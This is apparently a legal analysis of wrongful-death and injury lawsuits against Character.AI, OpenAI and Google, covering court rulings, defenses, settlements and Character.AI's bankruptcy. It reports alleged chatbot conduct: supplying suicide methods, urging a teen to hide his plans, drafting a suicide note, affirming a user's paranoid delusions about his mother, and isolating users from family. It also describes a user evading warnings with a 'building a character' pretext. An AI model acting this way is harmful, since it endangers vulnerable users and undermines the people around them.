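**Product or service.** Florida's strict liability law does not define "product". The legal guide that its courts follow gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway noted that courts had refused to treat the ideas in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books as products, and that they disagreed about social media platforms, citing Gonzalez Rogers's 2023 decision on one side. She also relied on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver sued the company, alleging that its app had distracted the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea in it.

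Conway did the same, holding that Character.AI is a product insofar as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning is convincing for age checks, since a working check might have kept him off the app regardless of what the characters said. It is less convincing for a character's claim to be human, which is both a design choice and a statement in the conversation.

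The companies argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that a business can defend its customers' rights, as a beer seller did before the Supreme Court when it challenged a law against selling to young men. But the companies still had to show that the characters' output was speech. They compared it to computer-controlled characters in video games and to conversations on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway wrote that they had not explained how a chatbot resembles those things.

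Conway took her approach from an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media moderation. If a platform's owners decide to remove posts that support a certain position and write software to do it, the software carries out their expressive choice. Barrett asked whether any human has chosen to exclude a message if the owners instead tell a language model to remove anything "hateful" and leave the definition to the model. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

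Google said it had not made or distributed the app. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable just because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. If those allegations were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective part, like a company that supplies a faulty thermostat for someone else's heater.

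Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, and Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew. Google spokesman Jose Castaneda told the ABA Journal that Google "has never had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's models.

The founders argued a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them because they had no connection to the state. Conway gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence that the company was a front for the two men. By August 2025, one founder was again asking the court to dismiss claims, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* page.

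She dealt with the other contested claims more briefly:

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Continues | By releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control. |
| Negligence per se | Continues | Neither side properly argued whether the chats broke a Florida law against simulating sex online with a child under 16. |
| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia says that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. |
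| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Characters claimed to be real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it. |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | Access to the app may not have been fair payment for his personal data. |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. |

The negligence per se claim in Garcia relied on a different kind of statute from those in the ChatGPT suits, which mostly cite laws against aiding suicide. The claim survived largely because the briefing was thin, so its survival gives later plaintiffs little support.

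### What the ruling left undecided

Conway decided only that Garcia would have a case if she could prove what she alleged. She did not find that Character.AI was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. She also declined to call chatbot output speech on the arguments in front of her, but she did not hold that it is unprotected, and the companies could have tried again with better arguments and evidence.

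Garcia's lawyers described the decision in stronger terms. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called it "truly historic". Jain said in a statement published by Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, that the judge had recognized a mother's right to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product that led to her child's death". The defect and its link to the death were still allegations.

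The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Conway applied Florida law, while most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. Other judges can still find it persuasive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, cites it as confirmation that courts are extending the social media reasoning to AI systems. One trial judge's preliminary ruling is too little to confirm that, but it gave SMVLC an example of its design argument working against a chatbot.

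### The free-speech objections

Conway's hesitation to treat chatbot output as speech drew the sharpest criticism. "Of course 'words strung together' are speech," Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, adding that the only real question is who is speaking. He thought the companies had caused some of the confusion by relying on users' right to receive the text, which let them avoid saying who created it. That may have been deliberate, since a company that calls itself the publisher of a chatbot's words could have that claim used against it in a defamation case.

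EFF identifies the speakers as the people who build and use a chatbot, arguing that its output can reflect their expressive choices. It warns that if the output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. The free-speech group FIRE worried that the court's mistake could last, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new medium sometimes become "defaults" for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also concludes that the ruling "misses the mark".

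On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told Conway that a language model's output should not count as speech because it comes from statistical methods and has no human intent behind it. The clinic also urged her not to end the case before anyone had gathered evidence. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia's lawyers also argued that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment would not protect the kind that had led to Sewell's death.

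The critics seem right that the output is speech. A company that trains a model to talk like a fictional queen has made creative choices, even if nobody there picks the individual sentences, and the danger of censorship is real. But that doesn't mean Garcia should have lost. People can be liable for speech that defrauds or defames someone, and a claim about missing age checks doesn't punish anyone for expressing an idea. Goldman himself was "extremely uncomfortable" about celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and used them for self-harm.

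He also repeated his objection to separating design from content, arguing that you can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He added that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, so an app can't be defective for lacking them. That argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, though requiring them for a general chatbot app would be harder to defend.

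Goldman feared that the claims against Google could make any company that lets others build on its model liable for whatever they make. He also noted that Google might have evidence of improvements after 2021, which would undermine the claim that Google knew the later app was defective.

FIRE supported an immediate appeal, and so did CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* page notes that the companies had no automatic right to appeal at this stage, so they needed special permission. The parties settled before any appeals court answered the question.

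### More families, and the settlements

Other families sued while Garcia's case was pending. Two families in Texas, whose lawyers included Bergman, filed in December 2024. One alleged that a chatbot had brought up self-harm with a 17-year-old boy and told him that it felt good. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, also sued. Juliana had confided in a chatbot based on a video game character. She died by suicide in November 2023, before Sewell's death.

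During this period, Character.AI introduced a more restrictive model for under-18s, notices after an hour of use, and pop-ups pointing to mental health resources. In November 2025 it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia got much of the protection for children she had asked for without a verdict, although regulators and senators were also pressing the company.

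In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, puts the number of settled cases at five, including Garcia's. The parties did not disclose the terms, so the settlements don't show what a chatbot death case is worth. The settlements also ended the best chance of an early appeal on whether chatbot output is speech, leaving that question to the OpenAI cases.

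### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It reported $50 million to $100 million in assets and, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, more than $50 million in debt. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

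The company used Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganizes or, as here, sells itself. The filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. A family with an injury claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy court and wait with the other unsecured creditors, who get paid only after lenders with collateral are repaid and the costs of the bankruptcy are covered. If Character.AI still owed a family money from a settlement, that family would normally be an unsecured creditor too.

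Suing the buyer instead is unlikely to work. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer would then get the app without the old liabilities, and the claims would attach to the money from the sale. Courts have sometimes made exceptions for people who had no proper notice of a sale, but a family can't count on that.

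The sale money may not cover many claims. Disney offered $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property, subject to any better offer at an auction planned for 1 December. The jury in *K.G.M.* awarded $6 million to one living plaintiff.

Bergman declined to comment on the filing. Asbestos lawyers have faced the same problem. Many asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, and their victims now often claim from trusts set up in the bankruptcies. Plaintiffs' lawyers also learned to look for other companies that had contributed to the harm and could still pay. In the Character.AI cases, that company is Google. The bankruptcy does not normally protect Google, so Conway's reasoning about defective parts could matter a great deal to families who have not settled. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI don't need that argument, because OpenAI both built GPT-4o and sold access to it.

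State attorneys general have raised a separate concern about users' conversations. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that they asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any sale of data. Those chats may also be the main evidence for a family that hasn't sued yet, so its lawyers would need to make sure someone preserves them.

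## Raine v. OpenAI and the later suits by Edelson PC

While families were still suing Character.AI, TJLP began preparing a case against OpenAI and brought in a new partner, Edelson PC. That case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is about a boy who used ChatGPT. Edelson has since sued on behalf of people who may never have used it, including a woman whose son killed her and the victims of a school shooting in Canada.

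### A firm built on class actions

Jay Edelson's firm became known for privacy class actions. It helped represent Illinois users in a suit over Facebook's face-recognition software, which Facebook settled for $650 million. Cases like that work because everyone has suffered the same thing. Facebook ran the same software on all the users' photographs, an Illinois statute set a sum for each violation, and nobody had to prove an illness or its cause. A ChatGPT death case is much closer to Bergman's asbestos work, which involved linking one person's disease to one company's product.

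Edelson also picks cases differently from SMVLC, which takes on thousands of families with similar claims. Edelson PC (2026) lists four separate injury and death suits against AI companies, plus seven from one shooting. The firm says its own technologists test and reverse-engineer AI systems. Like SMVLC, it works on contingency.

The firm advertises these cases as the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, the first to link a chatbot to a homicide, the first over stalking, and the first to allege that a chatbot helped plan a mass-casualty attack. The Associated Press article *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) supports the homicide claim. But Edelson also wrongly takes credit for "the first wrongful death case against an AI company". SMVLC and TJLP had sued Character Technologies for Megan Garcia ten months before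 *Raine*. The firm has also described its part in Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement inconsistently, saying in one place that it was "part of the team that helped secure" the money and in another that it "secured" it.

### TJLP's part in *Raine*

In a November 2025 petition, SMVLC, TJLP and The Lanier Law Firm wrote that TJLP investigated and began preparing *Raine* in summer 2025, building largely on its findings from the Character.AI litigation, and then worked on the case with Edelson. The petition led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). TJLP and Edelson filed *Raine* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) names both as the family's lawyers.

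Less than three months later, TJLP was "no longer counsel", according to the petitioners. They said it had been involved in every part of preparing and filing the original complaint, but gave no reason for its departure. Edelson's account of the case doesn't mention TJLP.

### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from southern California. His parents, Matthew and Maria, allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. From January 2025, they allege, it gave him information about suicide methods, and continued to do so after he told it in March that he had tried to kill himself. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. It suggested that his brother knew only the side Adam had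 let him see. In April it helped him draft a suicide note and told him he did not "owe them survival". He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his phone.

Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew for being too sycophantic, so the family's lawyers have to prove that the earlier versions he used were defective.

The Raine family's best evidence may be OpenAI's own monitoring. The company ran software that scored messages for signs of self-harm. According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, and Adam mentioned suicide 213 times while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

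The Raines also allege that a safer design was available, because OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, Bloomberg Government reports. The comparison is clever because it shows that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse when it wanted to. But refusing to print a song is a much easier decision than cutting off someone in distress, who might then have nobody to talk to. OpenAI can argue that it is sometimes safer to keep such a person talking and point him towards help. The Raines would reply that ChatGPT could have kept talking without giving him information about methods.

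The *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could survive if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The family also sues for wrongful death and under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to change its practices but doesn't provide damages. Unlike four of the suits that SMVLC and TJLP filed that November, *Raine* has no negligence per se claim based on the criminal law against aiding suicide.

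The family is suing OpenAI's companies, its chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whom the family has not yet identified. California lets plaintiffs sue unidentified defendants under "Doe" names and substitute the real names later. The family accuses the employees of removing safeguards to increase engagement, and the investors of pressing for an early release that cut safety testing short.

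An executive is personally liable only for wrongs he took part in, directed or authorized, so the family needs evidence about Altman's own decisions. Edelson told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". He said he expected to prove that the decision had added hundreds of billions of dollars to the company's value. Naming Altman as a defendant makes it harder for him to avoid questioning under oath.

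The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025. The new version alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules before launching GPT-4o, so that ChatGPT continued conversations about suicide that it would once have ended. It also alleges that OpenAI weakened the safeguard that should have directed suicidal users to help by telling the model to "assume best intentions" on the user's part.

These allegations moved the case from carelessness towards deliberate misconduct, which could greatly affect the damages because California allows punitive damages only when the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A company's failure to think of a safeguard is unlikely to qualify, but its conduct might if it understood what a safeguard was for and removed it to keep people talking.

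### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. OpenAI also said he had got detailed information about suicide from at least one other AI platform and one website.

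Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, since ChatGPT only has to have been a substantial factor in his death. They may hurt OpenAI's case, because the company learned of them from his messages to ChatGPT. His use of other sources is a stronger defense, because if he could find the same information elsewhere, it matters less that ChatGPT supplied it. The family would then have to rely more on the allegations that ChatGPT encouraged him and drew him away from people who could have helped.

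OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. A jury could take this as proof that the safeguards worked, or it could conclude that ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times and then carried on. The number means little unless one also knows whether ChatGPT stopped discussing methods after each referral or went on to give an answer.

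OpenAI's misuse defense relies on its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company said that Adam got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". His family says ChatGPT had suggested that kind of excuse to him.

The misuse defense looks like the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI foresaw that some users would talk about suicide, because it wrote a rule against doing so and built software to detect such conversations. California also lets minors cancel most of their contracts, so the terms of use may carry little weight against a 16-year-old.

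Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its filing that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and was ignored. A California jury can divide fault among everyone who contributed to a death, and the parents' damages would shrink if it found them partly at fault. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to raise the subject, even though doing so looks bad. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents, and if a jury believes that, OpenAI would have difficulty blaming them for not knowing.

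In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". The company said it had to disclose "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health to defend itself, The Decoder reports. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the complete transcripts under seal. The seal protects Adam's privacy but also prevents outsiders from checking which side has described the conversations fairly.

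The family replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about its flattery and safety. Edelson objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was built to work. He had already called OpenAI "despicable" for requesting footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised Adam in the previous five years. The requests for names make some legal sense, because those people might know of other causes for his distress, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed the footage.

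After the family sued, OpenAI announced alerts for parents and controls that let them limit how teenagers use ChatGPT. California courts don't let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because doing so might discourage companies from making them, but they do allow such evidence in strict-liability cases. So whether ChatGPT is a product could also determine how much the jury hears about the new controls.

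### The case on hold

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered *Raine* into the coordinated proceeding, over Edelson's objection. He paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. The two sides still had to discuss their existing disputes over evidence, but they could not ask a judge to settle them, and nobody could challenge the wording of a complaint. The order set no trial date. The pause made little difference to the newest cases, but it interrupted *Raine*, the oldest of the twelve, which had been running for five months.

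KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the San Francisco litigation was still pending on 1 December 2026. It had grown to 33 lawsuits by then, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, hired Edelson and sued OpenAI in San Francisco that December.

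The bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's paranoid beliefs over several months and taught him to trust nobody else. It told him that his mother was watching him, that delivery drivers and police officers were agents working against him, and that names on soda cans were threats. It also agreed that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. Soelberg posted several hours of videos of these conversations on YouTube. In them, ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and has a divine purpose.

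Collins and colleagues point out that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's complaint in *Raine* that the family quoted only parts of the record. If the missing chats contain nothing about violence either, the estate will have to prove that feeding an attacker's delusion about his victim is enough to make a company responsible for the attack.

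Adams's estate describes her as "an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". That alone is not a serious obstacle to a strict liability claim. A neighbor can sue the maker of a defective heater that sets fire to the apartment next door, for example. California's Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in 1969, partly because they have no chance to inspect a product or decide against buying it. Adams had even less chance to protect herself, since she allegedly didn't know what ChatGPT was telling her son.

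But Soelberg killed his mother on purpose, whereas a fire spreads without anyone deciding to spread it. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between a defendant's mistake and the victim's injury, unless the crime was a foreseeable result of that mistake. The estate can cite the old case, used by Kuhl in the social media litigation, in which a radio station was held liable for the death of a motorist who wasn't taking part in its contest. Murder is a much less obvious result of flattery, though, than reckless driving is of a race for cash. The estate's argument is strongest if the logs show that ChatGPT repeatedly presented Soelberg's mother, a specific, real person, as a threat to his life.

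Even if the estate won, it might recover less than plaintiffs in a suicide case. In California, a negligent defendant generally pays damages for grief and other noneconomic losses only in proportion to its share of the fault. OpenAI would ask the jury to assign most of the blame to Soelberg, whom the estate itself describes as already unstable.

Unlike *Raine*, the suit also names Microsoft, OpenAI's close business partner. The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". The estate also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of testing into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overrode the safety team's objections. The claim against Microsoft concerns its approval of the release, whereas Garcia claimed that Google had supplied parts of Character.AI. To prove the claim against Microsoft,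 the estate will need records of what the company knew and whether it could have stopped the launch.

OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and described its work on recognizing distress, but did not respond to the specific allegations. Murphy's order also paused this case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit by Soelberg's own estate.

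### *Gavalas v. Google*

Edelson's next case was against Google over its chatbot, Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel, sued in federal court in Northern California in March 2026. According to Edelson PC, the complaint alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into an immersive delusion that led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport before he died.

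Legally, the case is closer to *Raine* than to a case about danger to the public, despite the alleged attack. Jonathan used the product, and his father is suing over Jonathan's death, so the father doesn't have to prove that Google owed a duty to strangers at an airport. He can use the alleged attack as evidence of how severe Jonathan's delusion had become.

OpenAI's published account of GPT-4o's sycophancy doesn't describe Gemini, so Gavalas's lawyers will have to prove that Gemini was defective from his chats, expert testing and whatever Google's files contain.

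### The stalking case

On 9 April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says he used GPT-4o to write false, clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive, dangerous and psychologically defective, and sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. Doe argues that this was worse than ordinary harassment because the software let him quickly produce long, authoritative-looking documents.

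American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect one person from another. California makes exceptions when the defendant has a special relationship with either person, or when it helped create the danger. Doe can make a good argument for the second exception, because ChatGPT allegedly wrote the documents he used against her.

Doe's allegations about what OpenAI knew are also unusually specific. She says the company deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed and restored it the next day. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Doe later reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no further action. Police eventually arrested him, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats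 and assault with a deadly weapon.

If all this is true, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have identified the victim, because she had contacted the company. Doe can also describe restoring the account as something OpenAI did, and courts impose liability for harmful actions much more readily than for failing to step in. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts.

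Doe wants punitive damages and a court order barring OpenAI from using ChatGPT to provide therapy or produce diagnosis-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. Her experience shows why she wants the second restriction, but a ban that broad could cover a historian's question about Napoleon or a worried parent's question about a child. A court that regards a chatbot's output as speech would probably require a narrower order, such as one covering documents that target her.

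### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). Edelson's website wrongly places all eight deaths at the school.

Edelson filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco's federal court on 29 April. The plaintiffs include families of the dead and a 12-year-old girl who survived with catastrophic injuries. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, of aiding and abetting the shooter and, as Michigan Public (2026) reports, of giving her a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT.

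Most of the complaint, as Edelson PC summarizes it, is about events inside OpenAI eight months before the shooting. In June 2025, the company's monitoring software flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". A specialized safety team allegedly concluded that she posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The leaders allegedly refused and only closed the account. She opened another and continued. OpenAI has admitted that it banned the account and did not alert the police, and Altman apologized publicly in the week before Edelson sued. OpenAI has not admitted the alleged overruling of the safety team, on which much of the case depends.

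The victims need a court to accept that OpenAI had a duty to call the police. The closest precedent in California is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a patient who told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. It based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

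OpenAI rejects the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says the company asked the court on 7 December to dismiss the cases, arguing that it has no such "special duty to warn". Unlike a therapist, who has professional training and examines one patient at a time, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence for novels or games. *Tarasoff* also concerned an identifiable victim. The complaints describe a threat against "real people", but it isn't clear whether OpenAI's reviewers could have known who they were.

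Holding OpenAI liable because its staff reviewed an account also carries a risk, similar to the one that led Congress to pass Section 230. If reviewing a flagged account creates a duty to report it, a cautious company might review fewer accounts, or report thousands of harmless people to the police. The plaintiffs can answer that they are asking for a much narrower duty. They say trained reviewers had already identified a credible threat and recommended calling the police. A duty limited to such cases wouldn't require OpenAI to guess which violent stories were real threats, although companies might then discourage their reviewers from putting firm conclusions in writing.

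In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case if OpenAI's staff predicted violence during the alleged review.

The aiding and abetting claim looks harder to win because it requires substantial help in committing the wrong as well as actual knowledge. Closing someone's account is nearly the opposite of help, so the plaintiffs would probably have to rely on the second account and show that OpenAI knew who was using it and what she intended.

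The litigation grew in September, when students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Weichel reports that a Vancouver firm, Rice Parsons Leoni and Elliott, filed dozens of the suits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). He said the province intended to join the litigation, and it is now a plaintiff.

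Later that month OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia. It argued that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun regulation. According to Weichel, OpenAI said these considerations outweigh California's "generalized interest" in regulating companies based there. The argument is reasonable for the shooting but weak for the decision not to call the police, which the plaintiffs attribute to OpenAI's leaders. The company would gain from the move, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and use civil juries much less often. Its list of local institutions also suggests whom else it might blame.

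In its December motion, OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's behavior, saying the chatbot had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company denied that updates in autumn 2025 had made violent material easier for her to get. These totals raise the same problem as the 100 referrals in *Raine*. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but a company could also be expected to notice a user whose requests were refused 1,800 times.

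OpenAI again accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. This time outsiders should be able to check the claim, because a few days earlier a federal judge had refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

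## The seven suits filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025

Ten weeks after the Raines sued, SMVLC and TJLP filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 6 November 2025. Four suits are about people who died by suicide, and the other three were brought by people who survived delusions that they blame on ChatGPT. The lawyers reused much of the design argument from the social-media cases. These cases differ in that six of the seven users were adults and the main evidence is what ChatGPT wrote to the users.

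### The seven plaintiffs

Every suit alleges that GPT-4o had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers. The lawyers plead both claims under strict liability and negligence, and add a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The last column of the table lists each suit's other claims.

| User | Age | Alleged harm | Court | Further claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
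| Zane Shamblin, Texas | 23 | Died by suicide in July 2025 | Los Angeles | Wrongful death; negligence per se (aiding suicide and manslaughter) |
| Amaurie Lacey, Georgia | 17 | Died by suicide in June 2025 | San Francisco | Wrongful death; negligence per se (aiding suicide) |
| Joshua Enneking, Florida | 26 | Died by suicide in August 2025 | San Francisco | Wrongful death; negligence per se (aiding suicide) |
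| Joe Ceccanti, Oregon (his wife, Kate Fox, is suing) | 48 | Delusions, then death by suicide | Los Angeles | Wrongful death; negligence per se (aiding suicide) |
| Jacob Irwin, Wisconsin | 30 | Mania and psychosis, with several hospital stays | San Francisco | None |
| Hannah Madden, North Carolina | 32 | Delusions, debt and the loss of her job | Los Angeles | None |
| Allan Brooks, Ontario | 48 | Delusions, financial loss and a damaged reputation | Los Angeles | None |

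The lawyers' papers are inconsistent on some of these details. Their petition to join the cases, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. He was probably 26, the age Social Media Victims Law Center also gives in its announcement of the suits. The petition lists wrongful death claims for Madden and Irwin, who are alive. It also lists a negligence per se claim for Fox that Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* does not include.

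The Lanier Law Firm joined only the Shamblin case. Its lawyer Katheryn Rachel Lanier appears alongside the lawyers from SMVLC and TJLP, so McGuireWoods is wrong that the parents sued without a lawyer. Lanier's firm brought trial experience that SMVLC and TJLP lacked in this field, and it won *K.G.M.* the following March.

The stories differ considerably. Lacey, the only minor, allegedly asked ChatGPT a dangerous question, and it answered after he gave an innocent reason for asking. OpenAI would call that misuse, as it did in *Raine*. Madden began by asking about spirituality. ChatGPT allegedly told her that her parents had "played roles in a story too small for your soul", encouraged her to quit her job, and answered her worries about debt with "You're building alignment."

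Ceccanti's case raises a harder problem of timing. He came to believe he had made a monumental discovery about time, and his wife persuaded him to stop using ChatGPT. He then had a breakdown and was hospitalized. He improved, started using ChatGPT again, stopped with a friend's help, and died soon afterwards. The lawyers call the first breakdown withdrawal. OpenAI could argue that because he got worse both times he stopped, he had an illness that progressed independently of ChatGPT.

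### The Shamblin complaint

Zane Shamblin studied computer science and business at Texas A&M University and started using ChatGPT for coursework in October 2023. The *Amended Complaint* (2026) by the Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm compares his early chats with later ones. When he asked ChatGPT how it was going in November 2023, it replied that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. When he mentioned overthinking in January 2024, it encouraged him to see a therapist. By the end of 2024 it was greeting him in slang and by a nickname, and by June 2025 it was telling him that it saw him and wasn't going anywhere.

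This before-and-after comparison could help the family prove a design defect, because it suggests a safer alternative, which the April 2025 rollback didn't supply. OpenAI had already built and sold a ChatGPT that called itself a program and recommended therapy. OpenAI can reply that Zane's messages had changed too. He opened one chat with "ay whats good byte", and ChatGPT answered in the same style. ChatGPT was already writing to him in casual lowercase in January 2024, four months before GPT-4o came out, so GPT-4o can't explain the whole change.

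The complaint then describes Zane withdrawing from his family. He had finished his degree in May 2025 without applying for jobs and was avoiding his parents' calls. ChatGPT told him he didn't owe anyone his presence on his mother's birthday. When he didn't answer a call from his father, ChatGPT described this as a "power move". His parents asked police to check on him on 17 June, and they never heard his voice after that day. The complaint reproduces affectionate messages between Zane and his parents from before that summer as evidence that the hostility came from ChatGPT.

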